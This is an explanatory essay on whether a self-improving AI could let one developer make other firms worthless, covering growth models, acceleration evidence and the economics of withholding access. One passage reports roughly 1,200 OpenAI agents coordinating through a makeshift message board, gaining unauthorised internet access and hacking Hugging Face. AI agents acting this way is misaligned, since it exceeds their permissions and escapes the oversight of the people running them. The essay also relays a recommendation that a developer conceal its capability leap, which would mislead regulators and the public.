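# What happens to firms and the economy if one AI system can do almost any task better than humans

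## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and sell access to them, usually by subscription or by the amount of text a customer processes. Some people who follow the industry expect one of these companies to build a system that can improve itself and that soon does almost any task better than people. Its owner, they argue, could then enter any market it liked and make all other businesses worthless. The argument joins a prediction about technology to a prediction about competition between firms. Written out, it has five premises:

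1. AI that improves itself gives one developer a large lead.
2. That developer keeps its best system for its own use.
3. Its organisation can grow without the limits that ordinary firms run into.
4. Other firms own nothing that the developer needs for long.
5. All this happens before rivals or governments respond.

If all five hold, the conclusion is that other businesses become worthless.

The large lead would come from an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks such a feedback loop would widen the gap between the leading developer (the company that owns the most capable system at a given time) and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He also allows for loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Withholding,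 or keeping the system in-house, is a business decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disavowed it in an interview that Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* quoted in July 2026.

Support for the other premises is mixed. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can suddenly form one giant firm once they coordinate well enough, but firms shrink again when a few agents can supply the whole market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, casts doubt on the premise that other firms own nothing essential. It finds that AI models are the least concentrated layer of the industry and that concentration rises at each step upstream, towards memory chips and refined minerals. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supports the premise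 about speed. It predicts a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, while many political institutions continue to work at their old pace.

The argument's five premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If each had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, all five together would have about a 33% chance. But some premises matter more to the conclusion than others. A developer that sold access at a very high price could still take much of other firms' profit, so part of the conclusion holds even if the developer doesn't withhold access. But if other firms own something the developer needs, it has to pay them, however large its lead.

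### Where the argument comes from

The technological half of the argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how people could control it.

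In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed that all this would happen around 1978 and expected efficient robots to cause unemployment. He wanted the world to end up with a single machine controlled by the United Nations, and did not have a company in mind. In an endnote, he also wondered whether a brain above a certain size would have organisational problems it could not overcome, just as businesses and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations for the limits of human intelligence, but the worry applies directly to the premise that an AI organisation can keep growing.

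The economist Robin Hanson described the idea as a business plan in 2008, at the start of an online debate later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). His imaginary company, UberTool, finds a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It sells a few minor patents, keeps the main improvements to itself, and continues improving its tools until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson doubted that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse in 1968 and deliberately used its own tools to build better ones. Engelbart displaced no competitors and lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist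 on the other side of the debate, thought it mattered more how quickly a competitor's output improves its own ability. In his view, this explained why human brains came to dominate the world and Engelbart's team did not.

*The Last Company*, an anonymous essay from 2026, is a recent full statement of the argument. Its author expects the leading AI companies to build models three to five times as capable as Mythos, a version of Anthropic's Claude, and then to choose between selling these smarter models as before and keeping them for their own use to take over other industries. The author writes that "whoever builds ASI [artificial superintelligence] first will rule this economy".

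The essay's main example is an "Anthropic General Hospital", a hospital system that Anthropic designs from scratch around its best model. The scheduling works, the bills are right, the records software holds each patient's full history, and every practitioner can consult a medical version of Claude that runs on the hospital's own computers. The author asks whether patients would stay loyal to their old hospital, and sees no reason why Anthropic would not also open laboratories and a bank. Anthropic would then move into any industry with a lot of knowledge work and low start-up costs.

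The argument also covers risks to the developer. The greatest is that researchers take its secrets to a rival that pays more. Regulators and antitrust cases are a medium risk, because an AI lawyer could at least stall the courts. Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one, is a low risk as long as the public never gets access to the developer's system. The recommended strategy is to tell nobody about the leap in ability and to run the new businesses with no visible link to the developer.

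This business plan leaves a lot out. The author never says how to measure "five times Mythos", and the practical evidence consists of two experiments in which Claude ran a vending machine and a shop. Neither was a major commercial success. The author blames the model's limited intelligence and predicts that a better model would almost certainly turn a profit. That may be right, but it is the claim that needs evidence. The hospital also still employs human practitioners. Where antitrust law allows it, the author suggests buying an existing firm instead of building one, which makes sense only if that firm owns something worth paying for.

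A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend. Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, expects developers to keep their best models for a few fields, such as financial trading, where the total value of an advantage falls as more firms share it. They might still sell their second-best models to everyone else. This version does not require the rest of the economy to become worthless.

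### The economics, and three meanings of "worthless"

A firm is an organisation that combines workers, equipment and materials and sells what they produce. Its economic profit is what it earns beyond the full cost of its inputs, including a normal return on capital. Suppose investors have put $10 million into a bakery chain and could earn 8% a year elsewhere at similar risk. If the chain earns them $800,000 a year, its accountants report a profit, but its economic profit is zero.

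Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. A consultant's second report takes about as much paid time as the first, whereas an AI system costs a great deal to develop but very little to run each additional time. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, describe advanced AI as turning scarce, expensive talent into an input with a high fixed cost and a marginal cost at or near zero. If everyone has access to it, as they assume, cheap intelligence is a poor source of lasting profit, because a lone founder with many AI employees soon faces competitors who have them too.

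Elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another, most often how sales respond to price. If a 10% price cut raises the quantity sold by 20%, demand is elastic and customers spend 8% more in total. If the same cut raises the quantity sold by only 3%, demand is inelastic and total spending falls by about 7%. Chatterji and colleagues expect that when AI makes workers more productive, employment will grow where demand is elastic, but where demand is inelastic, one worker might replace many others.

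Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. If a customer would pay a developer $100 for an hour of computing power, using that hour for scheduling at the developer's own hospital costs the developer $100, even if the electricity costs only $20. A reader of Abramovitch's essay raised this issue by asking why the owners of shopping centres lease units to shops instead of running the shops themselves. Abramovitch replied that specialisation brings gains and most shops earn low margins, but that some businesses, such as trading, have such high potential margins that a developer would rather keep them.

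A complement is an input that becomes more valuable when another input, here AI, becomes cheaper or better. Whether AI ruins or enriches a business depends a good deal on whether the business owns complements, and also on what "worthless" means.

In the mildest sense, a business is worthless if it makes no economic profit, which is normal for firms in a very competitive market. The bakery chain above makes no economic profit, yet it pays its staff and its shares are worth about $10 million.

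A harsher meaning is that the company's shares are worth nothing. This happens when its debts exceed the value of everything it owns and can expect to earn. The owners lose their money, but someone else may go on using the buildings and machines.

The most extreme meaning is that the business has no part in production, because nothing it owns or does is useful to anyone at any price.

These can differ greatly when a company is badly managed. Suppose a company owes $400 million and owns a copper mine that produces $100 million of ore a year. Its managers spend $105 million a year extracting it, so the company loses money and goes bankrupt. The ore is still there, and competent managers could extract it for $70 million a year, leaving $30 million. If the deposit is large enough to last indefinitely, a buyer who wants a 10% return would pay up to $300 million for the mine. The lenders would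 collect that sum, and the shareholders would get nothing.

Suppose a leading developer's AI can run the mine for $50 million a year. The mine is then worth up to $500 million to the developer, but the developer has to outbid the competent human managers, so it pays at least $300 million. If two developers have equally good systems, their bidding pushes the price towards $500 million, and the old shareholders get back up to $100 million after the debts are paid. Better AI has raised the value of the mine because the two are complements. Copper ore is a scarce input, something production needs and nobody can quickly make more of. These figures are based on a steady copper price. If AI-run exploration opened many new deposits, the mine would lose value.

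A translation agency is in a much worse position. It has a leased office, some laptops, a list of customers and the skills of its staff. If AI translates well for almost nothing, the agency may lose its profit, its share value and its place in production all at once. The argument in *The Last Company* is plausible for businesses like this. Its conclusion extends to mines, ports, farms and chip factories only if other firms own nothing the developer needs for long.

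### What AI could do by late 2026

By December 2026, AI was already better than nearly all people at some very hard intellectual work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of the model, reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The model had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. When the index began, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so on 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic has since released a newer Fable model, so the current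 figure is probably higher.

Being better than humans at most tasks is still some way from being reliably better at every task, including physical ones. Small error rates add up over a long job. If a job has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job without an error only 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore reports the length of software task, measured in human working time, at which each system should succeed half the time and the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of its attempts at reasoning over professional documents, compared with 27% for its predecessor.

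Benchmarks also cover only certain kinds of task. *GDPval* (2026) tested models on knowledge-work tasks from 44 occupations and found that the best models at the time came close to industry experts in the quality of their work. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that such tests, including the Remote Labor Index, use well-defined and fairly self-contained tasks, so even very high scores would not show that AI could do a whole digital job.

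These tests also leave out physical work. A model that beat every human at hospital scheduling, billing and diagnosis would still need someone, or some machine, to lift patients and put in drips. Self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without any human labour, would be a far larger achievement than anything a computer-based test can measure. AI research, however, takes place mostly on computers. Forethought expects AI to speed up progress most in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as computer science, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. A developer could therefore have a system that accelerates its own improvement long before it has one that can run a hospital.

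## Whether self-improvement gives one developer a lasting lead

The argument's first premise is that AI progress accelerates once AI does the research, and that this acceleration puts one developer far ahead. Progress could accelerate without putting one developer far ahead, because several leading developers are automating their research at the same time.

### The standard growth model

Most recent models of the feedback loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe ordinary research:

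dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, A's growth rate halves every time A quadruples.

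AI changes what L means. Ord sets out the step that several recent papers take, which is to let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, or how much AI work a given amount of computing power (compute) can do. If AI does all the research, the research workforce is compute times efficiency, L = CA. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Putting CA in place of L gives:

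dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and the shape of the curve depends only on the exponent of A, which is r = 1+λ−β. When r is below 1, the technology keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A would reach infinity on a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to reach infinity, since some limit would stop it first. The exponent r exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra AI researchers speed up research more than its growing difficulty slows it down.

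The automated workforce could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do 20 million researcher-days of work per day, although the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI researchers are as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's models.

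### Two developers half a year apart

Suppose two developers follow the same path, with the rival half a year behind the leader. To keep the numbers simple, let dA/dt = A^r, with each developer starting at A = 1 and t counting the years since the leader started. For r = 1.5 the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)². For r = 1 it is A = e^t, and for r = 0.5 it is A = (1 + t/2)². Dividing the leader's A by the rival's gives the leader's advantage:

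| r | After 0.5 years | After 1 year | After 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 1.36 |

The premise that self-improvement gives one developer a lasting lead is partly sound. If a rival always stays exactly half a year behind while the technology accelerates, the gap in capability keeps growing, because each half-year brings more progress than the last.

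But the lead may not last if there is a limit to how efficient software can get. Suppose software can't become more than 100 times as efficient as it was at the start. With r = 1.5, the leader reaches this ceiling after 1.8 years. The rival's software is then only about 8 times as efficient as at the start, so the leader's is 12 times as efficient as the rival's. Half a year later the rival reaches the ceiling too and the lead is gone. Ord's list of possible ceilings includes the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, and most of these would stop both developers at about the same level. A leader could still do a lot of damage to other firms in half a year.

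### Generation time

AI improves in steps, which the smooth curves leave out. A developer has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement in determining whether growth can become infinite. His simplest illustration comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers run on computers that double in speed, each doubling halves the time needed for the next. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and an infinite number take place within four years. If every doubling took at least a month, growth could still be extremely fast but could never become infinite.

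Ord thinks such a floor is likely. Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can improve a model between runs, but it isn't clear by how much.

Shorter generation times also widen the gap between competitors. Suppose each generation is 50% better than the last and a rival is half a year behind. If a generation takes three months, the rival is two generations behind and the leader is 2.25 times as good. If a generation takes one month, the rival is six generations behind and the leader is more than 11 times as good. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, settle into fast exponential growth once that time stops falling, and finally level off. For two developers on the same path, the gap would widen during the acceleration, hold steady during the exponential growth and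 close as both levelled off.

### How close AI is to sustaining its own acceleration

All this depends on r, which is hard to measure. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. They define r slightly differently, as λ divided by β, but both versions cross 1 at the same point. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r equals the average of the three, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before, and AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half of fully automated research.

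These estimates are weak evidence. For two of the three subfields, the plausible range extends below 1. The data also come from years when developers were adding compute very quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added compute. This looks like the reason the average estimate of λ is as high as 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Duplicated work would have the opposite effect.

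A different approach starts from how much AI helps researchers now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the percentage gain in the efficiency of algorithms for each 1% increase in research effort
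- the increase in research effort when AI becomes more capable
- the increase in AI capability when algorithms become more efficient

They set the first number at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many AI tests on one scale, and estimate the third number at 6.5. The second number therefore has to be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a one-point rise in the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

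Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and by the end of that period its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, they would have needed to become about nine times as productive. The researchers think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so on these numbers AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. They also think the productivity gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

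The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the assumptions behind such efficiency estimates could move them by nearly a factor of ten. On the other hand, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

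Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the standard model's assumption that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much research it produces per unit of compute. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough, because greater efficiency alone leaves the tasks AI can't do as a bottleneck, and learning new tasks alone spreads the same chips over more work.

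Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. This happens in 49% of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is how quickly AI is becoming more efficient, which accounts for 45% of the total. Acceleration never sustains itself in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but it does in 85% of the fastest fifth.

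### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. The researchers think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, and that it would show up in areas where a computer can quickly check an answer, such as software, games and mathematics.

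The evidence so far is consistent with this. In November 2026, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks take judgment, and neither has an answer that a program can check.

Even within AI research, progress may come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI helps with only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, total compute use falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. The other process then uses nearly all of the remaining compute. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can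 at most double its speed.

A leading developer might therefore be years ahead of its rivals in chip code and mathematics but only slightly ahead in managing a hospital. Such a narrow lead would threaten software companies well before most other companies. The lead could still broaden. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system might discover how to make models that learn from a few examples while working, which would help in almost any job.

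### Feedback through chips and sales

The models so far hold compute fixed. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), the economists Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model several sectors that speed one another up. Better software can help engineers design better chips, which run more AI researchers, who write better software. Higher economic output also pays for more chips.

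Two feedback loops that would each die out alone can sustain each other. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.6% and hardware progress by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. Neither sector can sustain acceleration on its own, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 0.6% plus 0.5%, or 1.1%, and the acceleration sustains itself. With more sectors, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of these effects exceeds 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the effects multiply a balanced improvement across all the sectors, which is 1.1 in this example. As Chan and colleagues summarise the result, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain hard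 to automate.

These loops give one developer less of an advantage than a pure software loop would. New chips take years to bring into production, and manufacturers can sell them to every developer. A richer economy also gives all developers more customers. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same loop can run inside a single company. Better AI brings in more revenue, which the company can spend on chips and data to improve its AI further. This favours the leader, as long as it has products to sell.

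### The jump in OpenAI's pretraining data

The newest evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, a lead of half a year gives a developer the same advantage in loss as a lead of three and a half years did before.

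This is good evidence that OpenAI has started to improve its base models much faster, but it doesn't show why. The LessWrong user gw offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), which says that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the jump in similar terms. The earlier plateau also supports this account. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Any recovery looks steep after such a plateau, and a one-off recovery would not continue at the same rate.

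Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Conversely, two broader measures of capability show no break to match the one in the loss data. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* did find an earlier speed-up on three of the four broader measures it examined, at about the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering, a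 change of method made by human researchers.

The figures also don't show that OpenAI is ahead. Mowshowitz notes that developers use different training data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. The sample of unseen code was also small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be a measurement error, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Less than two weeks after OpenAI published its loss curve, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

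Newsroom America reports that a separate METR study suggests AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A one-time doubling makes any lead more valuable, but self-sustaining acceleration would require the speedup to keep growing.

### From fast progress to one developer far ahead

The result of the two-developer example depends heavily on the assumption that both have equal compute. Suppose r is again 1.5, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, but the rival has twice as much compute as the leader. The rival starts half a year late but progresses twice as fast from any given level. It catches up one year after the leader starts, when both are at A = 4, and then pulls ahead, so having more compute can matter more than starting first.

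Experiments need chips too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. If experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do, millions of AI systems doing research would spend much of their time waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data available would then rule out an intelligence explosion from software alone, but that researchers might find ways to learn more from small experiments.

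Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that many past algorithmic improvements helped more when developers trained with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With both at 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithmic quality to 1,000 changes nothing, but doubling compute as well raises capability to 400. In this example, a developer with too few chips would gain less from its own better algorithms than a rival that copied them and had more chips.

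In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also tie AI progress closely to compute. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the task length AI can handle. Compute limits therefore make a runaway lead from software alone less likely. But they would strengthen a leader that already owned the most chips, since its rivals could not make up the difference with better software.

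Copying the leader shortens a rival's delay. If the rival in the original example learned enough from the leader to be three months behind instead of six, the leader's advantage after 1.5 years would be 2.25 times instead of 4 times. Rivals can learn from published papers, from how products behave and through distillation. The example assumes that rivals are completely isolated, but no leading developer is today. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that even open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

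Researchers who move to competitors have a similar effect, because they take what they know with them. Automation could weaken this effect. Anthropic reports that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of its research and development work with people giving only general direction, up from 1% in March. AI systems can't resign and join a competitor. The developer can read everything they write, erase their memories and tell each group of them only what it needs to know. If a handful of people eventually supervise thousands of AI systems, far fewer employees will understand the whole project well enough to take it elsewhere. Ideas could therefore stop reaching competitors just as a lead becomes more valuable, which is the best reason to think that future leads will last longer than past ones.

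Secrecy would still be difficult. An AI researcher is a set of files, and a thief who copied them would have the leader's entire research workforce, provided the thief had the chips to run it. AI workers are also not always obedient. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to do security tests separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such agents could also expose their owner's secrets. Data centres are hard to hide, and investors usually want to know what they are paying for.

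For now, the developers are sharing more about their progress. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss data would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. Under the proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would commit not to cross a common limit until it was better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Keeping to such a limit would give a leader's rivals time to catch up. Because the commitment would be voluntary, a leader could ignore it and perhaps stay ahead for longer, but other developers might then abandon it too.

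To make a temporary lead permanent, the leader would have to use it to get something that a rival with equally good software would still lack. Long-term contracts for chips and electricity are the obvious candidates, because compute multiplies the speed of progress in the growth equation. But these contracts are expensive, and a developer that kept its best system to itself would have to fund them with money from investors, sales of weaker products or new businesses of its own.

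## Selling access to the system or using it to compete

A developer with a temporary lead can profit from it by selling access to its best system, or by withholding the system and using it to take over other firms' markets. The argument's second premise is that the developer would withhold the system.

In July 2026, Big Technology made a business case for withholding a model that depends on the size of the developer's lead. If one or two developers are far ahead, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several are level, none can charge much for a model, so they should sell products built on their models. Withholding makes most sense for a developer with a narrow lead, like the one OpenAI and Anthropic had at the time. Such a developer will probably have to compete on products soon anyway, and for a few months its best model lets it build products that its competitors can't. *The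 Last Company* predicts nearly the reverse, that a developer would withhold its model after a huge leap in ability.

The main cost of withholding access is lost sales. Businesses usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests. Closing the API would probably eliminate most of the revenue a developer earns from it, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

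Sam Altman rejected the idea that same week. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". A month earlier, Altman and Pachocki (2026) had written in *Built for broad benefit* that one of OpenAI's three main goals was to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system about as capable as people across most tasks. Altman repeated his warning in August, according to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

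These statements commit OpenAI to less than they seem to. A developer could give everyone a chat assistant and still refuse to let other software companies build on the model behind it. OpenAI also hasn't promised that the public will get each new system as soon as its own staff do.

### A worked example

Suppose an established firm makes a product for $100 a unit without AI. It could make it for $70 with a rival developer's model, or for $60 with the leader's best system. These figures include the cost of running the AI, but no markup for the leader.

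The firm will pay the leader at most $10 a unit for access, because at any higher price it would do better with the rival's model. If the leader enters the market itself, it can make the product for $60, but it has to charge less than $70 to take customers from firms that use the rival's model, so it again earns at most $10 a unit. Out of that it has to pay to acquire premises, licences and customers, which the established firm already has.

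If there is no rival model, the established firm's only alternative is to work without AI, and both figures rise to $40. If a rival has an equally good model, both fall to zero.

| Established firms' best alternative | Their cost per unit | Most the leader can earn by selling access | Most it can earn by entering, before set-up costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100 | $40 | $40 |
| A rival's weaker model | $70 | $10 | $10 |
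| An equally good model | $60 | $0 | $0 |

A bigger lead is therefore worth more to the developer, but it isn't by itself a reason to enter the market. Whether the developer enters matters a lot to established firms. If it sells access for the full $10, competition between them keeps the product's price at about $70. They stay in business and are worthless only in the sense that they make no economic profit. If the developer enters, they also lose their customers.

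Selling access also earns money faster. Suppose the industry sells a million units a month and the developer's lead lasts six months. If every firm bought access from the start, the developer would earn up to $60 million. If it entered the market instead and its share grew by two percentage points a month, which is quick for a new firm, it would sell 420,000 units over the six months and earn at most $4.2 million before set-up costs. Established firms would also need time to adopt the new system, but they could all start at once.

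### When entering the market pays better

In practice the developer won't collect the full $10 from its customers. If it can collect only $6, it earns more by entering their market whenever the set-up costs are below $4 a unit, assuming it could sell as many units itself. Entry is therefore attractive where the developer can earn little from selling access.

Access may be hard to price, for example, because the same amount of text can be worth far more to one customer than to another. Suppose the leader's system saves half of its customers $10 a unit and the other half $2. If the developer charges $10, it loses the second group, and if it charges $2, the first group keeps most of the benefit. The developer can charge the first group more by selling it a separate product, so it has a reason to build tools for particular industries even when it doesn't want to drive anyone out. Some advantages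 also shrink as more firms share them, as in Abramovitch's trading example.

Selling access can also leak the technology through distillation. 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese summary of press reports, reports a former Anthropic researcher's view that completely preventing this is basically impossible. Suppose selling access shortens a lead from 12 months to six. In the market above, the most the developer can earn from selling access then falls from $120 million to $60 million. To earn more by entering in secret, it would need to average more than half the market over the whole year, and it would still have to cover its set-up costs. The leak's effect on one market is therefore a weak reason to enter that market. But the leak also helps rivals in every other market and in AI research, so a developer that expected to pull far ahead might give up a lot of revenue to prevent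 it.

The best reason to enter is that established firms may be unable to reorganise. Big Technology mentions their ageing products and stubborn organisational structures. Suppose the firms in the example can cut their costs only to $90 with the rival's model and $85 with the leader's, so they will pay at most $5 a unit for the leader's. A new firm designed around the leader's system can make the product for $60, charge just under $90 and earn almost $30 a unit. Entering is then better than selling access unless set-up costs are more than about $25 a unit. The imaginary Anthropic General Hospital relies on this kind of advantage.

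A start-up with no old habits to change could also use the rival's model to make the product for $70 and undercut the established firms. The leading developer could then earn at most $10 again by entering the market, and it could earn the same amount by selling the start-up its better system. Firms that can't reorganise are in trouble either way, but they give the developer a reason to compete only if start-ups lack the money, skills or licences to replace them first.

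### Whether developers would compete their profits away

By contrast, some people predict that AI developers will earn very little from even the most capable systems. The essay *Is AI Really Eating the World?* argues that several developers will reach general AI at roughly the same time. They would then compete on price, which would fall a long way because running a model costs so little. Most of the benefit would go to the drug companies, engineering firms and retailers that use AI. The essay's evidence is that past leads have been short. GPT-4 was well ahead of other models when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but Anthropic's Claude 2 was comparable within six months.

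Self-improvement could make this outcome more likely. If AI systems rewrite their own software, and all of them use similar chips and training data, they may end up performing about equally well even if they started from different designs. This is the last row of the table, where the leader earns nothing by selling access or by entering. Competition between the firms that use AI would also bring the price of the product down from $100 towards $60, so most of the saving would go to their customers.

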